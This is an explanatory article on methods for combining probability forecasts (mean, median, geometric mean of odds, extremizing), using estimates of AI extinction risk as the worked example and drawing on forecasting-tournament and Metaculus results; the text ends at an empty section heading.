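# Combining forecasts of AI risk: means, medians and geometric means of odds

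## How do the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds combine forecasts?

A probability forecast is someone's estimate, between 0% and 100%, of how likely an event is. People who forecast the same event rarely give the same number, so anyone who wants to report the group's opinion or act on it has to combine the numbers into one. Statisticians call this pooling, or aggregation. The problem comes up in weather forecasting and economics, as well as in estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence, where two informed people can give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

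Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean gives 12.6%, the median 2%, and the geometric mean of odds 2.9%. A newspaper could report any of the three as the group's estimate without making an arithmetic error. The mean and the geometric mean of odds are by far the two most studied pooling methods, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). The literature usually calls them linear pooling and logarithmic (or geometric) pooling.

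### Odds and log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability, so a probability of 1% means odds of 0.0101.

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. For example, 10% becomes −2.20 and 90% becomes +2.20. This scale stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%, which causes most of the disagreement between the methods. Going from 10% to 1% is a change of 2.40 in log odds, and going from 1% to 0.1% is a further change of 2.31, even though the second move covers less than one percentage point.

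### The formulas

For $n$ forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the mean is their sum divided by $n$:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

The weighted mean is $w_1p_1 + \dots + w_np_n$, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. Their plain mean is 50%. If the third epidemiologist works less directly on polio, one might use weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which lowers the mean to 46%.

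The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest, or the point halfway between the middle two if their number is even. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of the weights, added in that order, passes one half. The epidemiologists' median is 60% with either set of weights. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a time-weighted median for its Community Prediction, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

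The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert every probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the $n$-th root, and convert the result back to a probability:

$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{pooled probability} = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the root into a division, so the same calculation is an ordinary average of log odds. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this perhaps the most natural way to see the method, and writes the weighted form as

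$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \dots + w_n\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$$

The epidemiologists' pooled forecast is 48.9% with equal weights and 44.5% with the unequal weights. The weights may also reflect each person's track record (performance weighting). Some forecasters multiply the average log odds by a factor above 1 to push the pooled forecast away from 50% (extremizing).

### The five forecasts, step by step

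The mean of the five extinction forecasts is (0.1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 50)/5 = 63.1/5 = 12.6%. Nearly four fifths of the sum comes from the one person who answered 50%. If the other four had all answered 0%, the mean would still be 10%. The median is the middle forecast, 2%.

For the geometric mean of odds, start by converting each forecast:

| Forecast | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001/0.999 = 0.001001 | −6.907 |
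| 1% | 0.01/0.99 = 0.010101 | −4.595 |
| 2% | 0.02/0.98 = 0.020408 | −3.892 |
| 10% | 0.1/0.9 = 0.111111 | −2.197 |
| 50% | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0 |

The product of the five odds is about 0.0000000229, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 0.02965. Converting these odds to a probability gives 0.02965/1.02965, which is 0.0288, or 2.9%. Averaging the log odds gives the same result. They add up to −17.591, their mean is −3.518, and the exponential of −3.518 is 0.02965.

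### What moves each number

Changing one answer at a time, and leaving the others as they were, shows how differently the methods behave.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Lowest cut from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 12.6% | 2% | 0.74% |
| Middle raised from 2% to 5% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Highest raised from 50% to 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
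| A sixth forecast of exactly 0% added | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

Dividing the lowest forecast by a thousand lowers the mean by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to show in the table. The median does not change, because the same person is in the middle. The geometric mean of odds falls to about a quarter of its former value, because dividing one of the five odds by a thousand divides the pooled odds by the fifth root of a thousand, which is about 4.

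Raising the highest forecast to 90% adds eight percentage points to the mean but only one and a half to the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds still responds strongly to forecasts near 0% or 100%, so it does not always favour low numbers. If the highest forecast were 99.9%, the geometric mean of odds would rise to 10.6%.

Each pooled number can be understood as the point closest to all the forecasts, with a different measure of closeness for each method. The mean minimizes the total squared distance from the forecasts, a fact that *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) uses for a weighted mean. The median minimizes the total distance without squaring, and the geometric mean of odds minimizes the total squared distance on the log odds scale. On that scale, 0.0001% and 0.1% are as far apart as 0.1% and 50%, although they are almost equal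 on the ordinary scale. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with two forecasts, 0.1% and 50%. Their geometric mean of odds is about 3%, while their mean, which is also their median because there are only two, is about 25%.

The last row of the table includes a forecast of exactly 0%. This affects the mean like any other low number, making it 63.1/6, and moves the median to halfway between 1% and 2%. But a forecast of 0% has odds of 0, so the product of the odds is 0 and the pooled forecast is 0%, whatever the others answered and even if there were six thousand forecasts. A forecast of exactly 100% likewise makes the pooled forecast 100%. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this behaviour "0/1 forcing". If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.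 Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that software that returns 50% in this case is following a convention rather than the pooling rule.

Forecasters do sometimes give probabilities of zero, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, so anyone who pools odds needs a policy for them. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping all probabilities within limits such as 0.1% and 99.9%, and Metaculus imposes exactly those limits on yes/no questions. The choice of limit matters when the event is rare. If the sixth person's 0% becomes 0.1%, the pooled forecast is 1.7%, but if it becomes 0.0001%, the pooled forecast is 0.5%, about a third as high.

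### Why the choice often makes little difference

Between 10% and 90%, log odds are close to a linear function of probability, so averaging log odds is much like averaging probabilities. For forecasts of 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 80%, the mean is 49%, the median 50% and the geometric mean of odds 48.9%. Tammet and colleagues compare rules on the pair 30% and 80%, for which the mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds 57%.

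With forecasts of 10%, 10% and 70%, the mean is 30%, the geometric mean of odds is 23.5% and the median is 10%. The gap between the first two is near the worst case for forecasts that all lie between 10% and 90%, which is about seven percentage points however many forecasts there are. The median has no such limit because it depends only on the middle of the group, but it stays close to the other two when the forecasts spread evenly on both sides of it.

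The line bends sharply below 10%. The mean of the original five forecasts is more than four times their geometric mean of odds, and that ratio grows as the low forecasts get lower.

### Why not simply take the geometric mean of the probabilities?

The geometric mean of the probabilities is easier to calculate than that of the odds, but the results for "yes" and "no" do not add up to 100%. Elkin and Pettigrew show this with the epidemiologists, whose probabilities that polio will be eradicated are 20%, 60% and 70%. The geometric mean of those is 43.8%. The epidemiologists' probabilities that polio will not be eradicated are 80%, 40% and 30%, and the geometric mean of those is 45.8%. The two means add up to 89.6%, which leaves about a tenth of the probability unassigned.

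Dividing each figure by the sum of the two fixes this. For eradication, 43.8/89.6 gives 48.9%, the same as the geometric mean of odds calculated earlier. The two methods always agree because rescaling leaves the ratio of "yes" to "no" unchanged, and the ratio of the two geometric means is the geometric mean of the individual ratios, which are the odds. For the five extinction forecasts, the unscaled figures are 2.5% for extinction and 84.7% for no extinction, and rescaling raises the 2.5% to 2.9%.

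Allard and colleagues show that the equivalence holds only for questions with two possible outcomes. With three or more, the rescaled answer can also depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Pooling their forecasts over "rain" and "no rain" gives a 50% chance of no rain, but pooling over "heavy", "light" and "none" gives a chance slightly above 50%, which neither person believes.

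### Scoring a forecast

Once outcomes are known, one way to judge pooled forecasts is by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Probabilistic Metrics and Proper Scoring Rules* calls someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and who forecasts 30% every day, "perfectly calibrated but useless".

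The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for rain on a day that stays dry scores 0.7² = 0.49. Some writers also add the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score, so *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score* (Honner, 2023) gives 0.98 for the same forecast.

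The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better, although Metaculus and Neyman leave out the minus sign, so higher is better in their versions. The 70% forecast on the dry day scores −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a log score of 4.6 and a forecast of 99.9% has 6.9, while their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite log score and a Brier score of 1.

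Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what they believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the honest 17% can expect a log score of 0.45 (lower is better), compared with 0.54 for one who gives 5% and 0.51 for one who gives 30%.

Here are the scores of the three pooled extinction forecasts in each possible outcome:

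| | Mean (12.6%) | Median (2%) | Geometric mean of odds (2.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.764 | 0.960 | 0.943 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0159 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Log score if it happens | 2.07 | 3.91 | 3.55 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

The highest forecast scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it does not, so a single question provides almost no evidence about which method is better. Suppose there were a hundred questions about less catastrophic events, each with these same pooled forecasts. Under the log score, the mean would do better than the geometric mean of odds if at least seven of the events happened, and worse otherwise. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be eight.

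## Should one average probabilities or odds?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in time to learn from the result, so the choice between the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds rests partly on arguments of principle. Much of the debate took place on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It began in 2021, when Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default.

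### Should an extreme forecast count for more?

Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, while an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. The mean of the probabilities is 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.01%, it would be 5.005%, so a tenfold change in the better-informed forecast makes almost no difference. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Sevilla prefers the geometric mean because the insider's evidence ought to affect the result.

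Alex Mennen, who defends the mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, replied to Sevilla in a comment that anyone who knows which expert is better informed should give that expert more weight, whichever formula they use. This is true, but even with nine tenths of the weight on the insider, the mean barely changes between the two cases, from 1.09% to 1.01%. Sevilla answered that the example works just as well if the two experts are equally knowledgeable.

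Mennen also denies that extreme forecasts must rest on stronger evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One thinks the coin is fair and gives every sequence about one chance in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The 10% forecast is less extreme, but it would take remarkable information about the coin to justify it.

One commenter on Mennen's post defended averaging odds with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in twenty million. Another commenter applied the same forecasts to the chance that someone will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the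 length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. Here the one in ten is the only forecast worth using, even though the numbers are the same as in the lottery.

A third commenter simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence. The probability of an event starts at 50% and changes as evidence arrives. Each expert reports the current probability at a random moment, without knowing how early or late it is. Later probabilities tend to be nearer 0% or 100%, so the more extreme forecasts usually come from the better-informed experts. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that it did so "for compelling reasons". Whether extreme forecasts deserve extra influence therefore depends on how the experts formed them.

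### Pooling before or after new evidence

Sevilla's other argument of principle is about updating on evidence. Experts who disagree about an event may still agree on what new evidence implies. Under Bayes' rule, they then all multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. A pooling formula is *externally Bayesian* if pooling before this update gives the same result as pooling after it. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to Madansky (1964).

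Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. They then see evidence that had a 90% chance of appearing if the event will happen and a 10% chance if it will not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The first expert's odds rise from 1/9 to 1 and the second's from 1 to 9, so their new probabilities are 50% and 90%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30%, then 79.4% | 70% |
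| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 75% | 75% |

The geometric mean of odds gives 75% either way because multiplying everyone's odds by 9 also multiplies their geometric mean by 9. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, weighted geometric pooling is the only formula with this property. On a yes/no question, the median of an odd number of experts also has this property, since the update leaves the same person in the middle.

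Elkin and Pettigrew explain why being externally Bayesian might matter in practice. Suppose a court wants to hold a company's board responsible for an injury if the board, as a group, thought the injury likely enough. If the pooling formula is not externally Bayesian, the board's liability may depend on whether the court pools the directors' opinions before or after updating them on the evidence.

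Mennen, again in reply to Sevilla, objects that new evidence should also change how much one trusts each expert. In the example, the expert at 10% gave the evidence an 18% chance of appearing (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), while the expert at 50% gave it a 50% chance. The second expert predicted the evidence better and so should get more weight. Elkin and Pettigrew raise the same objection with two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When the newspaper reports that it did, the racegoer who thought so has the better record.

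A 1968 theorem of Howard Raiffa's shows that the mean becomes consistent if each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the evidence. Here the weights change from 50% each to 26.5% and 73.5%, and the weighted mean of 50% and 90% is 79.4%, the same result as pooling first. Applying the new weights to the log odds changes the pooled forecast from 75% to 83.4%, and the geometric mean of odds is then no longer externally Bayesian.

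Sevilla agreed that weights should change when there is evidence about the experts, but questioned whether pooling provides any. Mennen holds that the new evidence itself provides evidence about the experts, which seems right. External Bayesianity is an advantage for a group that has a reason to keep its weights fixed, and Sevilla has always considered it a weaker argument than the methods' track record on real questions.

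### Probabilities that do not add up

Mennen's main complaint about odds pooling is that it can break a basic rule of probability. This can happen when exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, must happen and three experts each favour a different one.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
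| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |
| Median | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

For each outcome, the three odds are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/9, or 0.481, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. The pooled probability of "A or B" is 67.5%, but the pooled probabilities of A and B add up to only 65%. The gap is larger with the median, which gives "A or B" a probability of 75% but A and B only 25% each.

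The gap widens as the experts become more confident. If each gives 98% to their favourite and 1% to each of the other outcomes, the geometric mean of odds gives each outcome a probability of 14.6%, and these add up to only about 44%. The medians add up to 3%.

Several commenters proposed dividing each pooled probability by the total, which restores 33.3% here. Mennen answers that the forecast for A would then depend on which other questions the experts were asked. It would be 32.5% if they gave forecasts only for A, and 33.3% if they also gave them for B and C. No forecasts for B and C could lower the result. But if one knows in advance that an answer will raise a probability, one should have raised it already.

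Sevilla at first counted this example against odds pooling but later withdrew the concession. In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Sevilla points out that grouping outcomes also causes trouble for Bayesian updating. Suppose some evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if B is true and a 20% chance if C is true. Someone who thinks B and C equally likely gives it a 50% chance under "B or C", but someone who thinks B three times as likely as C gives it 65%. Two people can therefore agree about how the evidence bears on each outcome and still disagree about how it bears on a group of them. A commenter on the paper saw this as a common mistake in applying Bayes' rule rather than a paradox in the rule. The commenter has a point, because each person's probability for "B or C" equals the sum of their probabilities for B and C, both before and after the evidence, whereas probabilities obtained by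 pooling odds may not add up this way.

No formula that gives weight to several people's opinions has all the attractive properties. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, when a question has three or more outcomes, weighted means are the only formulas that always give results that obey the rules of probability, keep any probability on which everybody agrees, and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the forecasts for that event. But a weighted mean with fixed weights is externally Bayesian only if one person has all the weight.

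### Using the pooled number in a decision

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to Sevilla's recommendation on different grounds. Suppose one can choose between a certain benefit worth 10 and a chance of a benefit worth 500. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean of these probabilities is 5.05%, which gives the gamble an expected value of about 25 and makes it the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1% and an expected value of about 5, which makes the certain benefit better.

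If the sceptical expert instead says 0.0000001%, the mean hardly changes and the gamble is still worth 25. But the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%, so the gamble would not be worth taking even if the prize were a thousand times larger. If the sceptic said exactly 0%, no prize would be large enough. Ord finds this plainly wrong when another expert puts the chance at 10%. Expected value is proportional to probability, so using the mean gives the same result as calculating the gamble's value from each expert's probability and averaging the two.

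Ord did not conclude that the mean is always best. In another of Ord's cases, two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and the decision depends on how long it will last. The mean of the probabilities, 5.05%, implies an expected lifespan of 19.8 years, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, or about 100 years. Ord prefers to average the lifespans implied by each expert's estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, which gives 505 years.

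These figures can all come from one state of belief, even though they look inconsistent. If each expert has an even chance of being right, the risk of failure in the first year is 5.05%. Each year of survival then makes the optimistic expert more credible, and after ten years without failure the annual risk is down to about 2.7%. Applying a single pooled probability every year leaves out this learning. More broadly, Ord advises keeping the whole spread of forecasts for as long as possible and pooling only at the end of the calculation. Sevilla thinks one should pool first, but agrees that the spread shows how much new information could change the answer.

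Ord also imagined two surveyors who put the chance that a rented house will collapse tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds suggests that it is safe to stay, but Ord would not stay. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that two reasonably calibrated people would almost never differ so much. In such a case, either one of them has decisive information, such as having seen how a coin landed, or something has gone badly wrong. Ord answered that scientists do report such numbers when they build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and make no allowance for the chance that the model is wrong.

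Sempere's reply is a good one for the surveyors, but it doesn't help with the choice between 10 and 500. A disagreement between 10% and 0.1% is common in forecasts of AI risk, and it is enough to reverse the decision.

### What do the experts know?

Another of Ord's examples shows that no formula can be right in every situation. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately write down the probability that C will win. Both write 50%. A player holding the king would have written 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win.

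The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 50%. Treating the two forecasts as independent evidence gives only 67%. C's chance was 1/3 before anyone looked, which means odds of 1/2. Each player's card doubled those odds to 1, so counting both cards doubles them twice, to 2. Reaching 100% requires knowing how the players' information is related. Sevilla replied that this kind of dependence is unusual, and later connected the example to a formal condition on how much each extra forecast adds.

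Mennen gives a more everyday case in which the right answer lies outside the range of the forecasts. Two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by 3, so together they divide the odds by 9, giving a combined probability of 10%. But if both had started at 10%, the same two forecasts of 25% would combine to 50%. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule that multiplies the experts' odds together, and finds that it agrees with the paper's own method when the evidence is independent and the experts start at 50%.

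In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a possibly biased coin and then each watch a separate set of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Averaging their probabilities for each possible bias gives a distribution with two peaks, although the 200 tosses together point to a fair coin. Geometric pooling gives a single peak in the right place, but the peak is wider than the evidence justifies, as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses rather than 100 in 200.

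When the two people report only their probability of heads on the next toss, averaging those probabilities works well. Suppose both start out regarding every bias as equally likely, then one sees 90 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 50 in another 100. Their forecasts for the next toss are 89.2% and 50%. The mean is 69.6%, close to the 69.8% that someone who had seen all 200 tosses would give, while the geometric mean of odds gives 74.2%.

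### The link with scoring rules

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, connects each pooling method to a way of scoring forecasts. Neyman illustrates the result with two experts who say 10% and 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could copy one of the two forecasts at random. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, they would score 0.53 on average if the event happens and 0.13 if it does not. The mean, 30%, scores 0.49 and 0.09, which is 0.04 better in both cases. Any other forecast improves on random copying by less than 0.04, or not at all, in at least one of the two cases.

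Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, has the largest guaranteed advantage over copying a random expert. Copying scores 1.498 on average if the event happens and 0.399 if it does not. A forecast of 25% scores 1.386 and 0.288, which is 0.11 lower, and therefore better, in either case.

Neyman expects the geometric mean of odds to do better than the mean of probabilities under both the Brier score and the log score, and does not conclude that people should pool according to the score they face. The lesson is that people should choose both a score and a pooling method according to how much they think differences between small probabilities matter. Someone who thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% is important has a reason to use the log score and pool odds, while someone who would round both to zero has a reason to use the Brier score and average probabilities.

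This guidance is hard to apply to extinction, because the two reasons favour different methods. The difference between 0.01% and 1% matters enormously when billions of lives are at stake, which favours averaging odds. But those stakes affect the decision through expected value, and for expected value Ord's argument favours averaging probabilities.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* also explains what each method calculates. The geometric mean of odds gives the probability that, if correct, would make the experts least wrong on average under the log score. The mean is the probability of the event if one expert, chosen at random, is correct.

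### When exactly one model is right

Supporters of pooling odds accept an exception. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who favours the geometric mean of odds for most purposes, wrote that the mean of the probabilities is exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. Sevilla adopted the same rule for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that transformative AI will arrive by a given date, first assuming it will come from systems like today's language models and then assuming it will come from simulated brains. The overall probability is the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each assumption is.

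Some of the disagreement among experts on AI risk comes from incompatible views of the world. One expert may expect AI systems to slip out of human control by default, while another may expect control to remain an ordinary engineering problem. The mean would be the right way to combine the first expert's 50% and the second's 0.1% if each expert gave only the probability that follows from their own view, and one of the two views had to be correct.

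However, people who give a probability of extinction are usually expected to have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Someone who says 10% may think catastrophe is likely on one set of assumptions and very unlikely on another. Experts also read each other's arguments and share much of their evidence, and there is no guarantee that any of their numbers is correct. This looks more like the situation for which Sevilla recommends averaging odds. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in such estimates, also calls the geometric mean of odds a good default for experts who are peers, though with a number of exceptions.

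The description probably fits some experts and not others, and it is hard to tell from a forecast alone whether the expert has already allowed for being wrong. Someone who can't decide between the two descriptions has, in effect, two exclusive models of the experts, and can apply the agreed rule to those models. For the five extinction forecasts that ranged from 0.1% to 50%, the mean was 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.9%. Giving each description a 50% chance produces an answer just under 8%, and even a 20% chance that exactly one expert is right raises the answer from 2.9% to 4.8%.

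## What has worked best on questions whose answers are known?

Questions about elections, wars and prices usually have answers within months, so researchers can score pooling methods on hundreds of them. The largest early test came from the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015 the project competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the research arm of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

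*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people. An extremized geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the average log odds by a factor above 1, had the best Brier score. With a factor of 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%, and one of 20% becomes 6%. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median.

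As well as extremizing, the project's own formula discounted older forecasts and gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy or effort, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). The best behavioural predictor of a person's accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. The formula beat the project's other methods in all four years and the plain mean of a control group by as much as 60%. That figure doesn't show how much extremizing contributed, because the weighting and discounting also differed.

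*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, found that prices in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, were more accurate than the plain mean of the project's forecasts. But forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. One explanation, from *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, is that plain averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling out random noise, while more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more of the forecasters' information.

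Weighting by track record does not always make pooled forecasts more accurate. It did not for American football games, where the plain mean performed well.

### The formulas on Metaculus

In 2021 a forecaster who writes as Simon M tested Sevilla's recommendation on 847 yes/no questions from Metaculus, which typically had about 80 forecasters each. Simon M scored each formula twice, first counting everyone equally and then giving more weight to people who had updated recently. Lower scores are better.

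| | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Log, equal weights | Log, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds came first in every column, but recency weights mattered more than the choice of formula. They lowered the Brier scores by 0.013 to 0.016, while the gap between the best and worst formulas was at most 0.008. Even the mean with recency weights beat the geometric mean of odds without them. A Metaculus formula that also accounted for each forecaster's track record did better still, scoring 0.110 and 0.359, although on only 722 questions.

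On the 330 most recent questions, every formula scored better and the Brier gaps shrank. With recency weights, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094. Under the log score, the gap between the median and the geometric mean also nearly closed, but the mean still scored 0.020 worse than the geometric mean, almost the same gap as before. The log score depends more on forecasts near 0% and 100%, where the mean is less extreme than the other two.

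### Why a group should be more confident than its members

Suppose five people start at 50%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 60%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds all give 60%, but combining the independent evidence, as in Mennen's example of two experts at 25%, gives 88%. If all five people had read the same newspaper article instead, 60% would be right. The correct extremizing factor is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and most real groups fall between the two.

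*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for extremizing, or moving a combined forecast further from 50%. The first is that each person allows for their own ignorance, but the group as a whole knows more than any of its members. The second is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose evidence supports 2% can be too high by dozens of percentage points but too low by only two, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't do this to the median or, arguably, to the average of log odds.

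*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) compares a group's forecast with that of an imaginary "oracle" who knows everything the members know. The average is likely to need more extremizing when the members know more in total and their information overlaps less. The average forecasts of superforecaster teams, whose members the Good Judgment Project picked from the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year, often need little or none. Team members share their evidence before they forecast, so each member's forecast already reflects much of what the group knows.

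### How much to extremize

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Neyman and Roughgarden, derives a factor from theory. In the paper's model, someone chooses a pooling method, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows to make that method perform as badly as possible. The best factor against this adversary approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

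The result assumes that the experts' information meets a condition called *projective substitutes*. Roughly, each extra forecast must add less to the group's knowledge than the one before. Ord's card game doesn't meet this condition, because the second card adds more than the first.

Neyman and Roughgarden's proof is about estimates of quantities, such as prices, and they say that probability forecasts are "not our setting". Sevilla applied the factor to log odds anyway and tested it on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. All the scores below use recency weights.

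| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, theoretical factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric mean of odds, theoretical factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

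The theoretical factor did as well as 1.55, which Sevilla had chosen because it scored best on the same questions. Mennen suspected that pooling odds might do better than averaging probabilities simply because it tends to give more extreme forecasts and the forecasters were underconfident. When each method used its own best factor, the gap between their log scores fell from 0.022 to 0.005, so most of the advantage of pooling odds on these questions came from its more extreme forecasts.

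### Fitting the factor in hindsight

Simon M objected that some extremizing factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, but the same factor may not improve future ones. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards, so extremizing had much less underconfidence to correct. Simon M also thought extremizing made less sense on a site where people can see each other's forecasts, because their information overlaps more.

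Sevilla proposed choosing whichever extremizing factor would have worked best on the previous 100 questions. Simon M tested this in sequence, applying each factor only to questions it had not been fitted to. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts did only very slightly better than the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. Sevilla's 899-question test is more favourable to extremizing, but it covers many of the years in which the community was underconfident.

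Too large a factor can also make forecasts much worse. Sevilla at first suggested a factor of 2.5, which turns a forecast of 5% into 0.06%. If the event does not happen, the change improves the log score by 0.05. If it does happen, the change worsens the score by 4.4, so it improves the average score only if such events happen less than about once in 87 times. In Simon M's test, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted geometric mean of odds, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386.

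### The baseline decides the direction

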